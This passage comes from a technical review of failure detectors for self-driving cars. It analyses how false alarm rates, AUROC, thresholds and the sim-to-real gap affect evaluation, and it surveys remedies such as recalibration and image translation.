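This false positive rate is 5,400 times lower than 15%. Even if recall stayed at 86%, precision would be only 46% (0.86 / 1.86), because false alarms would still slightly outnumber correct ones. A detector that makes a decision every tenth of a second makes 3.6 million decisions in 100 hours, so its false positive rate per decision would have to be even lower, about 0.00003%.

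Kuhn's test set is too small to measure such low rates. Its 255 undisturbed sequences last 42.5 minutes in total, and one false alarm among them amounts to 0.4% of the sequences. If false alarms occur independently, developers would need about 300 hours of safe driving without any to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours.

The base rate also affects how much worse than a false alarm a failure must be to justify a given threshold. For the detector that uses only the car's motion, Kuhn lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 because missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms. If the scores are accurate probabilities on the balanced data, this threshold is right when a preventable failure is only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. With one dangerous window in 36,000, however, a score of 0.45 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 44,000, so the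 same threshold is right only if a preventable failure is about 44,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why AUROC can hide poor precision

The AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, but a car can use only the very lowest of these. A detector could catch no failures at rates below 0.0028% and still have an AUROC close to 1, because those rates make up only 0.0028% of the curve's horizontal axis. The AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, so it stays the same when failures become rarer and precision falls sharply.

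The detector SRP had an AUROC of 0.833 and an AUPRC of 0.261 for the planner DriveTransformer. Another detector in the comparison did no better than chance and had an AUPRC of 0.080, which suggests that about 8% of the frames were dangerous. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe frames, SRP flagged 30% of the dangerous ones, so about a third of the flagged frames were dangerous. That share would be far smaller in ordinary driving, where failures are much rarer than on these test routes.

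The definition of a dangerous frame affects both AUPRC and AUROC. When Liang and colleagues counted the last three seconds before a failure as dangerous instead of the last one, the same SRP detector's AUPRC rose from 0.176 to 0.315 and its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.803. Advani varied the size of error in LaneSegNet's map that counted as a failure. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.75 metres reduced the share of failed frames from 80% to 14%, but the AUROC of a detector that used internal features stayed between 0.70 and 0.78, so AUROC alone would not show that failures had become much rarer.

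### Frames, windows and trips

A false positive rate per window cannot be converted into a rate per trip without knowing how the false alarms are distributed. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of safe ten-second windows. A half-hour trip contains 180 windows, so if the false alarms are independent,

share of trips with a false alarm = 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16%

If the false alarms instead fill a few trips completely, only 0.1% of trips are affected. Both detectors have the same false positive rate per window, but the one whose false alarms are spread out would disturb 160 times as many trips.

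Recall depends on the unit too. The next table gives results for two planners from the SRP experiments, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe frames. Temporal consistency measures how much the car's recent plans and commands change. Task-aware risk varies the movements of nearby vehicles and measures how this affects the planned path. The last column covers the first failure on each route, which counts as caught if the detector flagged at least one frame in the two seconds before it.

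| Planner | Detector | Dangerous frames flagged | Failures caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 14.5% | 50.5% |
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 30.0% | 49.7% |
| VAD | Task-aware risk | 10.9% | 73.9% |
| VAD | SRP | 55.9% | 71.3% |

SRP's alarms lasted longer, so it flagged two to five times as many dangerous frames as the other detectors, but it caught slightly fewer failures. Longer alarms may be more useful for automatic braking, because the car can wait for confirmation before it brakes. If the system only sounds a single warning, the number of failures caught matters more.

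Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes themselves, which a developer could not do for future drives, so they repeated the test with thresholds chosen on separate routes. On VAD, the share of failures caught by task-aware risk fell from 74% to 21%, while SRP's share rose to 81%. On DriveTransformer, the share caught by temporal consistency rose to 60% and SRP's fell to 44%.

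The rise for temporal consistency is strange, because this detector flagged fewer safe frames than the original limit allowed, and a stricter threshold cannot catch more failures with the same scores. The published figures may be averages over several tests with different thresholds. The ranking of the detectors on DriveTransformer is therefore uncertain, but the sharp drop in the performance of task-aware risk on VAD shows how much a result can depend on a threshold chosen with the test data.

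### One warning or ten in a row

Requiring several flagged frames in a row filters out isolated false alarms. Cheng and colleagues tested how this rule affects the share of highway collisions that a detector catches, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of safe frames.

| Flagged frames required in a row | SelfOracle | EvoEye's detector |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 34.7% |

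SelfOracle seems better when one frame is enough, but a detector can easily flag one frame by chance. The three seconds before each collision contain about 59 frames. A detector that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of them in

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

of collisions. It would also flag at least one frame in practically every safe run, since a typical run has hundreds of frames. SelfOracle's 97.3% is therefore very weak evidence that it can predict collisions. A random detector would almost never flag ten frames in a row, so the results for ten frames are more informative, and there EvoEye's detector did almost three times as well.

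The highway test included only 25 collisions, and the percentages are averages over three trained versions of each detector, so they correspond to 26 of 75 possible detections for EvoEye's detector and 9 of 75 for SelfOracle. The detectors ranked in the same order in the intersection test, which had 92 collisions. When ten frames were required, EvoEye's detector caught 72.1% and SelfOracle caught 44.2%. Time-to-collision and RSS, the two rules that need no training, caught at most 1.1%.

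Waiting for ten frames takes about half a second, roughly a fifth of EvoEye's average lead time. Cheng and colleagues count a safe run as falsely flagged after a single flagged frame, however many flagged frames in a row they require before a collision. A car that waits for ten frames would ignore many of those false alarms. A fairer comparison would use the same rule for both kinds of run and set each detector's threshold so that all detectors falsely flag the same share of safe runs.

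### A checklist for published results

1. Did the researchers split the data by drive or route? With a random split, a detector can do well just by recognising scenes from its training data. Liang and colleagues used 132 routes to train SRP, 44 to choose settings and thresholds, and 44 to test it. When they later applied the same thresholds to new routes, the false positive rate varied between 2.7% and 6.4%, so even a careful split does not guarantee a stable rate.

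2. Is the base rate realistic? The most useful figure is the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, along with how many hours the researchers tested. If a paper gives only recall and the false positive rate, readers can recalculate precision for a realistic failure rate, provided they know how long each counted unit lasts.

3. How well does a simple method do with the same training labels? On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency had an AUPRC of 0.127, less than half of SRP's 0.261. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the measurements behind it, its AUPRC rose to 0.231 and its average lead time came within 0.014 seconds of SRP's. Most of SRP's apparent advantage had come from training on failures. A simple baseline also beat the detector that used internal features in Advani's audit.

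4. Did the test include kinds of failure that were absent from the training data? A detector may do worse even when only the roads are new. For the planner UniAD, SRP caught 71% of failures on new routes from the benchmark it had trained on, but 44% on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark. Both tests covered the same categories of failure, so they do not show how SRP would handle a new one.

5. How many failures did the detector flag early enough for the planned response? An average over caught failures leaves out the missed ones. With a stricter threshold and three flagged frames required in a row, EvoEye's detector gave an average warning of 2.03 seconds on the highway but caught only a third of the collisions. Counting each missed collision as zero seconds lowers the average to 0.68. If a handover needs seven seconds, the relevant figure is the share of failures flagged at least seven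 seconds ahead.

6. Did the driving system control the car, and did the alarms trigger a response? Advani's tests used recorded human drives. In the SRP tests the planners did control the car, but the alarms had no effect on the driving, so the results measure prediction and not prevention. The tests of Argus and RiskMonitor did include a response and measured how many collisions it prevented. Such a test should also include long stretches of ordinary traffic to measure how often the car brakes or stops without need.

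## How the sim-to-real gap affects a detector

The detectors SelfOracle, ThirdEye, EvoEye and SRP were developed and tested entirely in simulators. On a real car, a detector receives different images and monitors a vehicle that responds differently to the same commands. Its scores may shift so far that the alarm threshold is no longer suitable, or the car may fail in ways that never occurred in simulation.

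### The parts of the gap

*RALAD* (2025) lists lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users as sources of the gap. Delays also contribute, because a real car's computer, steering and brakes take time to respond.

| Part of the gap | What differs | Likely effect on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Noise, lighting, textures, backgrounds | Reconstruction error and uncertainty shift |
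| Vehicle physics | Grip, steering response, slopes | The car takes other paths and fails in other places |
| Delays | Computing time, slow steering and brakes | Corrections come late, and alarms leave less time to react |
| Other traffic | How people hesitate, merge and give way | Warning signs learned in simulation may not appear |

The effect of camera noise on reconstruction error is easy to estimate. If an autoencoder copies the scene but not the noise, then on average

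error on noisy image = error on clean image + σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise of 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to SelfOracle's mean error, which was 0.038 in the earlier worked example. Raising that mean to the 5% threshold of 0.056 would take noise of about 0.13, which is a very grainy picture. Cloudy skies, patched asphalt and unfamiliar buildings probably matter more than noise, because they change large areas of the image. The error can also fall. A plain grey motorway may be easier to copy than a simulated forest, and the detector would then miss more failures.

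Changes in what the driving system perceives can also change how it fails. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) prepared simulator-trained driving systems for a full-size car. One step, still in simulation, gave the systems a view of the scene estimated from a single camera. The best system then completed only 8 of 30 runs. Another ran red lights in 16 runs, and a third collided in 12. A detector trained only on collisions would have learned to treat the red-light violations as safe driving.

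Delays affect both the car and the detector. At 108 km/h, a car travels three metres in a tenth of a second, so a late correction can make it weave. EvoEye's detector reads ten frames, which cover about half a second. If a slower computer supplied only ten frames a second, the ten frames would cover a full second, and everything in them would appear to move twice as fast.

Some evidence on the effect of other traffic comes from within a single simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested four of the strongest driving models on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as staying behind pedestrians walking on the road. A score combining driving quality and success rate fell by 53.6% on average, although the physics and image style stayed the same. They do not argue that their results apply directly to real roads, but real traffic also contains behaviour that a simulator's designers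 left out.

### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose that a detector's scores for safe simulated driving follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.010. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean:

threshold = 0.040 + 2.33 × 0.010 = 0.0633

Suppose also that windows before a failure have a mean score of 0.070 and the same standard deviation. The detector then catches 75% of them. The table shows what would happen on a real car if developers kept this threshold, assuming 1,200 safe three-second windows an hour.

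| Real scores compared with simulated ones | False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 1.0% | 12 | 75% | 0.98 |
| All scores 0.01 higher | 9.2% | 111 | 95% | 0.98 |
| All scores 0.02 higher | 37% | 447 | 99.6% | 0.98 |
| All scores 0.01 lower | 0.04% | 0.5 | 37% | 0.98 |
| Only safe scores 0.01 higher | 9.2% | 111 | 75% | 0.92 |

Shifting all the detector's scores up by one standard deviation multiplies the false alarms by nine. With the same shift downward, the driver gets a false alarm every two hours, but the detector misses almost two thirds of the failures. The AUROC stays at 0.98 in both cases because the order of the scores does not change. Testers who measured only the AUROC on real data would therefore not notice the shift.

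In the last row, real roads look unfamiliar even when the car is driving safely, so safe and dangerous scores move closer together. Raising the threshold to 0.0733 would bring the false positive rate back to 1%, but recall would fall to 37%. Recalibration can correct a uniform shift in scores but not a loss of separation between safe and dangerous driving.

### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured such differences by comparing a Donkey Car, an electric model car at 1:16 scale, with its digital twin, a simulated copy. The real track was indoors, 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and they used a photograph of it to build the simulated track. They also matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real one.

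The study used DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, the three lane-keeping networks from the SelfOracle experiments. The researchers trained one version of each on 30 simulated laps of human driving and another on 30 real laps. All six versions then drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The physical car never ran a network trained in the simulator, so the study does not measure how such a network performs on real images.

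The simulator records the car's distance from the centre of the road, but the physical car has no sensor for this, so Stocco and colleagues estimated it from the camera images. They used image translation to make simulated images look real, then trained a network to predict the car's position from the translated images, using the positions recorded by the simulator as labels. On 6,638 real images, the predictions were off by 2.34 centimetres on average, about 4% of the road's width. The car was standing still in these images, at one of five set distances from the centre, so the error may be larger when it is moving.

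In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles did not differ significantly between the physical and simulated cars, but the cars' paths and uncertainty did differ significantly, by amounts that varied by network.

| Network | Difference in lateral position | Rise in uncertainty on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | small | negligible |
| Chauffeur | large | small |
| Epoch | negligible | large |

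The physical car's paths were less smooth than the simulated car's, with sharper turns and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and slow mechanical parts caused this. Measurement error may also have contributed, because the simulated positions were exact and the physical ones were estimates.

Epoch's result is the most troubling for a detector because its uncertainty rose the most, although its position on the road hardly changed. A threshold set in the simulator would have produced extra false alarms for a car that was driving about as well as before. Chauffeur's path changed the most, but its uncertainty rose only slightly.

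The labels in the table describe the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a large difference is at least 0.8 and a negligible one is below 0.2. If scores were normally distributed, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations would raise the false positive rate from 1% to about 6%, while a negligible shift would keep it below 2%. Uncertainty scores are probably not normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

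The car's hardware also affected the score. To measure uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, the researchers passed each image through the network 64 times in the simulator but only 16 times on the car, which had to process about 20 images a second. If the network's outputs are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the measured variance is about 18% of the true variance with 64 passes and 37% with 16. A score with more random variation exceeds a high threshold more often, even if its mean is the same.

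### Corrupted and adversarial images

Next, Stocco and colleagues tried to make the cars fail. They ran 570 laps with corrupted images, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The corruptions included noise, blur, artificial weather, altered brightness and lower resolution. They ran another 72 laps with adversarial images, which contained a pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. Software also altered the physical car's images, so the experiment does not test whether simulated fog looks like real fog.

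| Test | Laps | Stayed on the road | Left it and recovered | Left it for good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corruptions, simulated car | 285 | 88 | 45 | 152 |
| Corruptions, physical car | 285 | 79 | 15 | 191 |
| Adversarial, simulated car | 36 | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Adversarial, physical car | 36 | 14 | 0 | 22 |

With corrupted images, the physical car failed in slightly more laps than the simulated one (206 compared with 197), but it was much less likely to recover. The increase in failures came from two kinds of corruption. With changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, the physical car completed 7 of 45 laps successfully, compared with 18 in simulation. With blur, it completed 13 of 75, compared with 21 in simulation. It did slightly better than the simulated car with noise, artificial weather and reduced resolution. A detector trained on the simulated laps would therefore have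 underestimated the danger of changes in brightness.

The adversarial images caused 22 failures on the physical car, compared with 32 in simulation. Chauffeur accounted for eight of the ten extra successful laps. Stocco and colleagues think the natural variation in real images weakens the attack.

Each lap also got a severity score based on the type of failure and where on the track it happened. The two cars had the same score in 58% of the corruption tests and 56% of the adversarial ones. Each car drove only one lap per condition, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

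### Choosing physical tests by simulated uncertainty

Stocco and colleagues also examined whether simulation could help developers decide which physical tests to skip. They took 86 tests that the simulated car had passed and averaged the network's uncertainty over each simulated lap. They selected the tests with above-median uncertainty for the physical car and checked this selection against the physical results.

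| | Failed on the physical car | Passed on the physical car |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected | 21 | 21 |
| Skipped | 4 | 40 |

The method skips 44 of the 86 physical tests (51%). It skips about half because it uses the median, so the more important result is that half of the selected tests failed, compared with 9% of the skipped ones. The selected tests caught 21 of the 25 failures, while a random choice of 42 tests would have caught about 12.

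The paper reports 5% missed failures in which the car left the road for good, but this is 4 out of all 86 tests. Those 4 are 19% of the 21 failures of that kind. The estimated saving of 13 hours is also doubtful, because at the paper's figure of five minutes per test, skipping 44 tests saves less than four hours.

These results support using uncertainty to rank tests, but they are weak evidence that it would work as an alarm. An alarm has to sound during the drive, but the researchers averaged uncertainty over a whole lap. They also used the simulated car's uncertainty to predict the physical car's failures, and did not test the physical car's own uncertainty as a warning. Ranking avoids the problem of a shifted threshold, because the same tests stay above the median even if every score doubles.

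False positives also matter much less when choosing tests. Of the 61 tests that the physical car passed, 21 had been selected, a false positive rate of 34%. Each of these added five minutes of unnecessary testing, whereas a driver would soon switch off a detector that raised false alarms at that rate.

### The same driving system in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came closer to isolating the causes of the gap. They used a Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor similar to lidar, and tested each driving system in four settings:

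- a complete simulation
- vehicle-in-the-loop, in which a real car moves around a real room but its driving system receives simulated sensor data
- mixed reality, in which software adds virtual objects to the real sensor data
- a fully real test

One driving system was a version of DAVE-2 trained on real camera images. The other was a chain of modules that found obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. Neither system failed in any setting when the obstacles were easy to see. The table shows how many runs failed when the researchers put obstacles on and just after a bend, or moved the test to a new room with a different track.

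| Test | Driving system | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacles near a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles near a bend | Depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the camera-based system, a detector trained on simulated failures would have learned to raise an alarm at obstacles that the real car passed safely. It would also have had no examples of the real car's failures in the new room, because the simulator did not reproduce them.

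The gap between simulated and real images mattered more than the gap in physics. The camera-based system still failed near the bend when a real car replaced the simulated one, but not when mostly real images replaced the simulated ones. Simulated images with obstacles had a structural similarity of 0.21 to real ones (1 means identical), while the mostly real images reached 0.93. When the researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs succeeded, so its earlier failures had come from perception.

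The simulated physics had errors as well. With the same steering commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns. The throttle results are hard to interpret, because the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% farther than the real one at a 70% lower average speed. Tests of a model car at walking pace provide little evidence about tyre grip at motorway speed. The study also provides little evidence about delays, because the driving systems ran on the same workstation in all four settings.

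The camera-based network was trained only on real images, so the simulated ones differed from its training data. For a detector trained in simulation, the change would be from simulated images to real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap.

### Using several simulators

If a failure depends on one simulator's quirks, it may disappear in another. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used this idea to predict failures in the Donkey Car's digital twin. They generated roads in the simulators BeamNG and Udacity, grouped them by features such as the number and sharpness of bends, and calculated how often the car failed in each group. For each group, they multiplied the failure probabilities from the two simulators. A group with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 gets a combined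 value of 0.4, while a group where the car fails in only one simulator gets zero.

For DAVE-2, the combined values correlated with failures in the digital twin at 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity alone. The combination was only slightly better than BeamNG for Epoch and slightly worse for Chauffeur. When the networks drove with images translated to look real, the correlations for the combined values fell to between 0.42 and 0.46. Those versions of the networks also drove better, so there were fewer failures to predict.

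*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* reports how often failures recur across BeamNG, Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator. Of the failures found by searching in a single simulator, 47% were valid, meaning they were not specific to one simulator. Searching in two simulators separately and then comparing the results raised the share to 65%, and running each test in both during the search raised it to 70%. In one example, the same network stayed in its lane on a 70-metre road in Udacity but left the lane in the other two simulators.

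The driving networks in that study had trained on images from all three simulators, so unfamiliar images probably explain little of the disagreement. The share of failures that were valid also depended on which simulators were used. For DAVE-2, it was 99% with BeamNG and the Donkey Car simulator, compared with 55% with BeamNG and Udacity.

More than half of the failures found in a single simulator may therefore be poor training examples for a detector that has to work elsewhere. Agreement between simulators is weak evidence about real driving, because they can share errors. Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator, for instance, use the same physics engine. Neither study included a physical car, and *Mind the Gap!* found that the physical Donkey Car's paths differed from those of its digital twin.

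### A full-size car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulation with track tests of a full-size Lincoln MKZ running Baidu Apollo 3.5. They built a digital copy of a test site in California and simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. Of 1,294 simulated variations, 2% were unsafe. They repeated seven of the variations on the real track, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian.

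| Result in simulation | Variations | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe variations | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation predicted the outcome of 19 of the 23 track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. It was less accurate about distances. In one variation, the closest approach was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. In the run that was unexpectedly unsafe, the distance was 1.9 metres instead of the simulated 5.9. Simulation was therefore useful for finding dangerous situations, but its labels could be wrong for individual runs.

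Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues entered the timings from four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times. The real path still differed from the simulated paths by 3.5 to 6.4 times as much as the simulated paths differed from one another, so random variation between runs explains only part of the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

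Recordings from inside Apollo suggest why the car behaved unsafely. Before the collision, perception had lost the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, the planner switched between giving way and driving on. In the sixth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A detector that looks for changes of plan, such as Kuhn's path detector, might have flagged the four planning failures. EvoEye's detector, which reads Apollo's messages, could have had trouble with the collision because the pedestrian was missing from the perception data.

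### Has anyone tested a simulator-trained detector on a real car?

A brief literature search found no experiment that trains a misbehaviour detector in simulation and tests it on a real vehicle, although one may exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had assessed many leading monitoring tools only in simulators. They named two early steps beyond simulators, a monitor called Marmot and a collision-avoidance technique called React.

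The direct evidence so far is about driving systems rather than their detectors. The studies with model cars measured changes in images, uncertainty, paths and failures, and the study with the Lincoln measured how often simulated outcomes recurred on a track. None of these studies measured a detector's recall or false positive rate before and after the move to a real car. The claim that thresholds set in simulation will often be wrong on the road is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one for detectors that use camera images or uncertainty.

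Some experiments come close to testing whether a misbehaviour detector trained in simulation works on real vehicles. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, report near-perfect generalisation across real and simulated driving data, but their detector looks for unusual inputs rather than misbehaviour. *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (2023) does study failing drivers, using over three hours of driving collected from physical model cars with deliberate faults, such as speeding and noisy controls. Its detector was trained on physical cars, so the results do not show whether one trained in simulation would work on them.

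A detector's score does not always shift clearly when the surroundings change, so developers cannot assume that the detector will recognise conditions it was not trained in. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) trained an autoencoder on images from a real model car in one building and tested it on images from another. The likelihood scores for the two sets overlapped considerably, so the score alone could not reliably identify the unfamiliar images.

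Driving networks provide further indirect evidence, and their results vary widely. In *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-driving Policy with Sim-to-real Transfer* (2022), a network trained in simulation failed almost at once on a small real robot, with a survival time of 1 compared with 60 for two versions adapted for the transfer. In *Towards Sim2Real Transfer of Autonomy Algorithms using AutoDRIVE Ecosystem* (2023), another simulator-trained network drove a small physical car for several laps without a collision or major deviation, possibly helped by artificial variation in its training images. Detectors might vary just as much. A good result for a driving network does not guarantee one for a detector, because the network can tolerate a small steering error, while a similarly small shift in a detector's scores can multiply its false alarms.

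Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest evaluating monitors with vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests, in which a real car can collide with a virtual obstacle without damage. Researchers could measure recall and lead time with realistic delays, and mixed reality would also include real camera noise. Measuring a low false alarm rate would still take hundreds of hours of uneventful driving, but their study included just over 20 hours of real driving.

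## Adapting a detector to real driving

Developers have four main ways to adapt a simulator-trained detector to a real car. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | Data it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Several hours of normal real driving | Safe and dangerous scores that overlap |
| Translate simulated images | Unlabelled real images of similar roads | Differences in physics, delays and traffic |
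| Train on mixed data | Real recordings, with labelled failures if the detector is supervised | Failures missing from both sources |
| Retrain on data gathered in use | Continuous recordings and a measure of driving quality | Failures that this measure misses |

### Resetting the threshold

Developers record the real car driving normally and compute the detector's scores on the recording. They then set the alarm threshold so that the share of these scores above it, which are false alarms, is acceptable. For SelfOracle, this means refitting the gamma distribution to the new scores. The method needs no recordings of failures and leaves the detector's network unchanged.

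At a false positive rate of 1%, an hour of driving split into three-second windows produces about 12 false alarms. By chance, the count could easily range from 5 to 19, which would give a measured rate between 0.4% and 1.6%. Ten hours narrow this range to about 0.8% to 1.2% if the windows are independent. Neighbouring windows are similar, however, so developers need more than ten hours of driving for this precision, and it should cover all the light and weather the car will be driven in.

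*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) shows that a fixed threshold can fail even when a detector moves from one simulator to another. Its detectors flag changes in a robot's physics, with thresholds set to flag 1% of normal windows in the first simulator. In the second, they still flagged 1% of normal windows on flat ground but up to 7% on rough ground, where the best detector also missed one in five abnormal windows.

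Evidence from real robots that recalibration helps is weak. In *SAFECAST* (2026), a failure detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real recordings reached an F1 of 0.52 on real robot runs, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated only on real recordings. Their AUROCs were 0.41 and 0.23, both worse than chance on the usual scale. The comparison also omits the simulation-trained detector with a threshold set in simulation, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of recalibration.

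Another option is to let the correction vary with the driving conditions, as Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, did on a physical Donkey Car. Their network looks at one camera image and predicts the probability that the car will still be safe a short time later. An autoencoder's reconstruction error measures how unusual the recent images are:

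ρ = (error − μ) / 2σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from normal driving that the autoencoder did not train on. When the images are unusual, the system moves the predicted probability towards 50% by dividing its log-odds by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2, for example, turns 95% into 81%.

Mao and colleagues fitted this correction on normal and artificially altered data, then tested it with real darkness, blur, biased steering and processing delays. The average gap between predicted and actual safety was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from the reconstruction error. This was true even for the steering and delay faults, because they soon took the car to places where the images looked unusual. The correction makes the probabilities more accurate, but an unusual scene that the car handles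 well still gets a lower safety score.

### How CycleGAN translates unpaired images

If real images make safe and dangerous scores overlap, developers can retrain the detector on simulated images that look real. Pairs of matching images would make the translation easier to learn, but photographing a real road from exactly the same position as each simulated image is rarely practical. CycleGAN, which Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, describe and test, works without pairs:

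1. Collect simulated and real images of similar scenes. The real images need no labels.
2. Train one network, the generator *G*, to make simulated images look real. Train a second generator, *F*, to make real images look simulated.
3. Train a discriminator for each direction. One learns to distinguish real images from *G*'s output, the other to distinguish simulated images from *F*'s output. Each generator learns to produce images that its discriminator gets wrong.
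4. Translate each image to the other style and back, and penalise any difference from the original. For simulated images *x* and real images *y*, the penalty is: mean |*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*| + mean |*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|.
5. After training, keep only *G*. Translate every simulated frame and give the result the label that the simulator recorded for the original.

Stocco and colleagues transferred labels this way to estimate their model car's position on the track. For a misbehaviour detector, the label could be "collision within three seconds".

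The transferred label is correct only if the translation preserves everything the label depends on. The penalty in the fourth step does not guarantee this. If *G* moves the edge of the lane by 20 centimetres and *F* moves it back, the penalty is zero, but the translated image shows the car in the wrong position. A generator can also remove a distant pedestrian or make textures flicker between frames. Flicker would be a particular problem for a detector like Kuhn's, which uses differences between images.

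Lambertenghi and Stocco tested a lane-keeping network and a vehicle detector on simulated, translated and real images. Several translation models brought the lane-keeping network's steering errors to about the level found on real images, but none brought either network's uncertainty closer to its real level. Developers of a misbehaviour detector that uses the driving network's uncertainty would therefore still have to reset its threshold on real driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that translating images does not address differences in how simulated and real vehicles respond to commands.

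### Diffusion models and reconstructed streets

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by text or another image. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce the sim-to-real gap. Fourteen of them used diffusion models and 12 used generative adversarial networks, the family that includes CycleGAN.

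In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to add weather and landscapes that a simulator lacked. Their most reliable method keeps the road's pixels, which the simulator identifies exactly, and repaints everything else. A separate network then finds the road in the original and new images, and the system discards the new image if the two road shapes differ too much. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method.

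Diffusion takes seconds per image, so Baresi and colleagues trained a faster CycleGAN-type network to imitate its results during a simulation. Over 108 simulated runs, this method exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions did. It added 2% to the running time. The runs could provide many labelled failures for a detector. However, adding snow to the images does not make the simulated road slippery, and nobody checked whether a real car would fail in the same places.

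*Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) reports tests on small and large real vehicles in which a driving network often left its path when images were not translated, but completed several runs when they were. CycleGAN was still faster than the diffusion method. The tests measured driving, so they don't show whether translation would also improve a detector's alarms.

Developers can also start from a real recording and reconstruct the street. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions, from which a computer can render new viewpoints. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, used it to reconstruct a 450-metre street in Munich where a Volkswagen Passat had driven with a version of DAVE-2. The same network drove the street three times in each setting:

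| | Real street | Reconstructed images | Ordinary CARLA images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Path outside the real car's corridor | 0% | 67% | not reported |

A detector trained on ordinary CARLA images would have learned from three failures that did not happen on the real street. These failures did not occur with the reconstruction, but the car was still outside the corridor of the real runs for two thirds of its path, by about half a metre on average. The real car never failed, so the experiment did not test whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure.

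Reconstructed streets can also produce misleading labels if the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 656 test drives with replayed traffic, and 195 ended in a collision that was not the planner's fault, usually because a recorded vehicle hit the car from behind. When the other vehicles could react, only nine drives ended in such a collision. The number of collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly.

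### Do image-quality scores predict a benefit?

Researchers often judge translated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distribution of features in generated images with that in real ones. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more similar. But *DriveCtrl* (2026), which translates simulator videos while keeping their frame-by-frame labels, warns that FID does not measure whether a scene makes sense.

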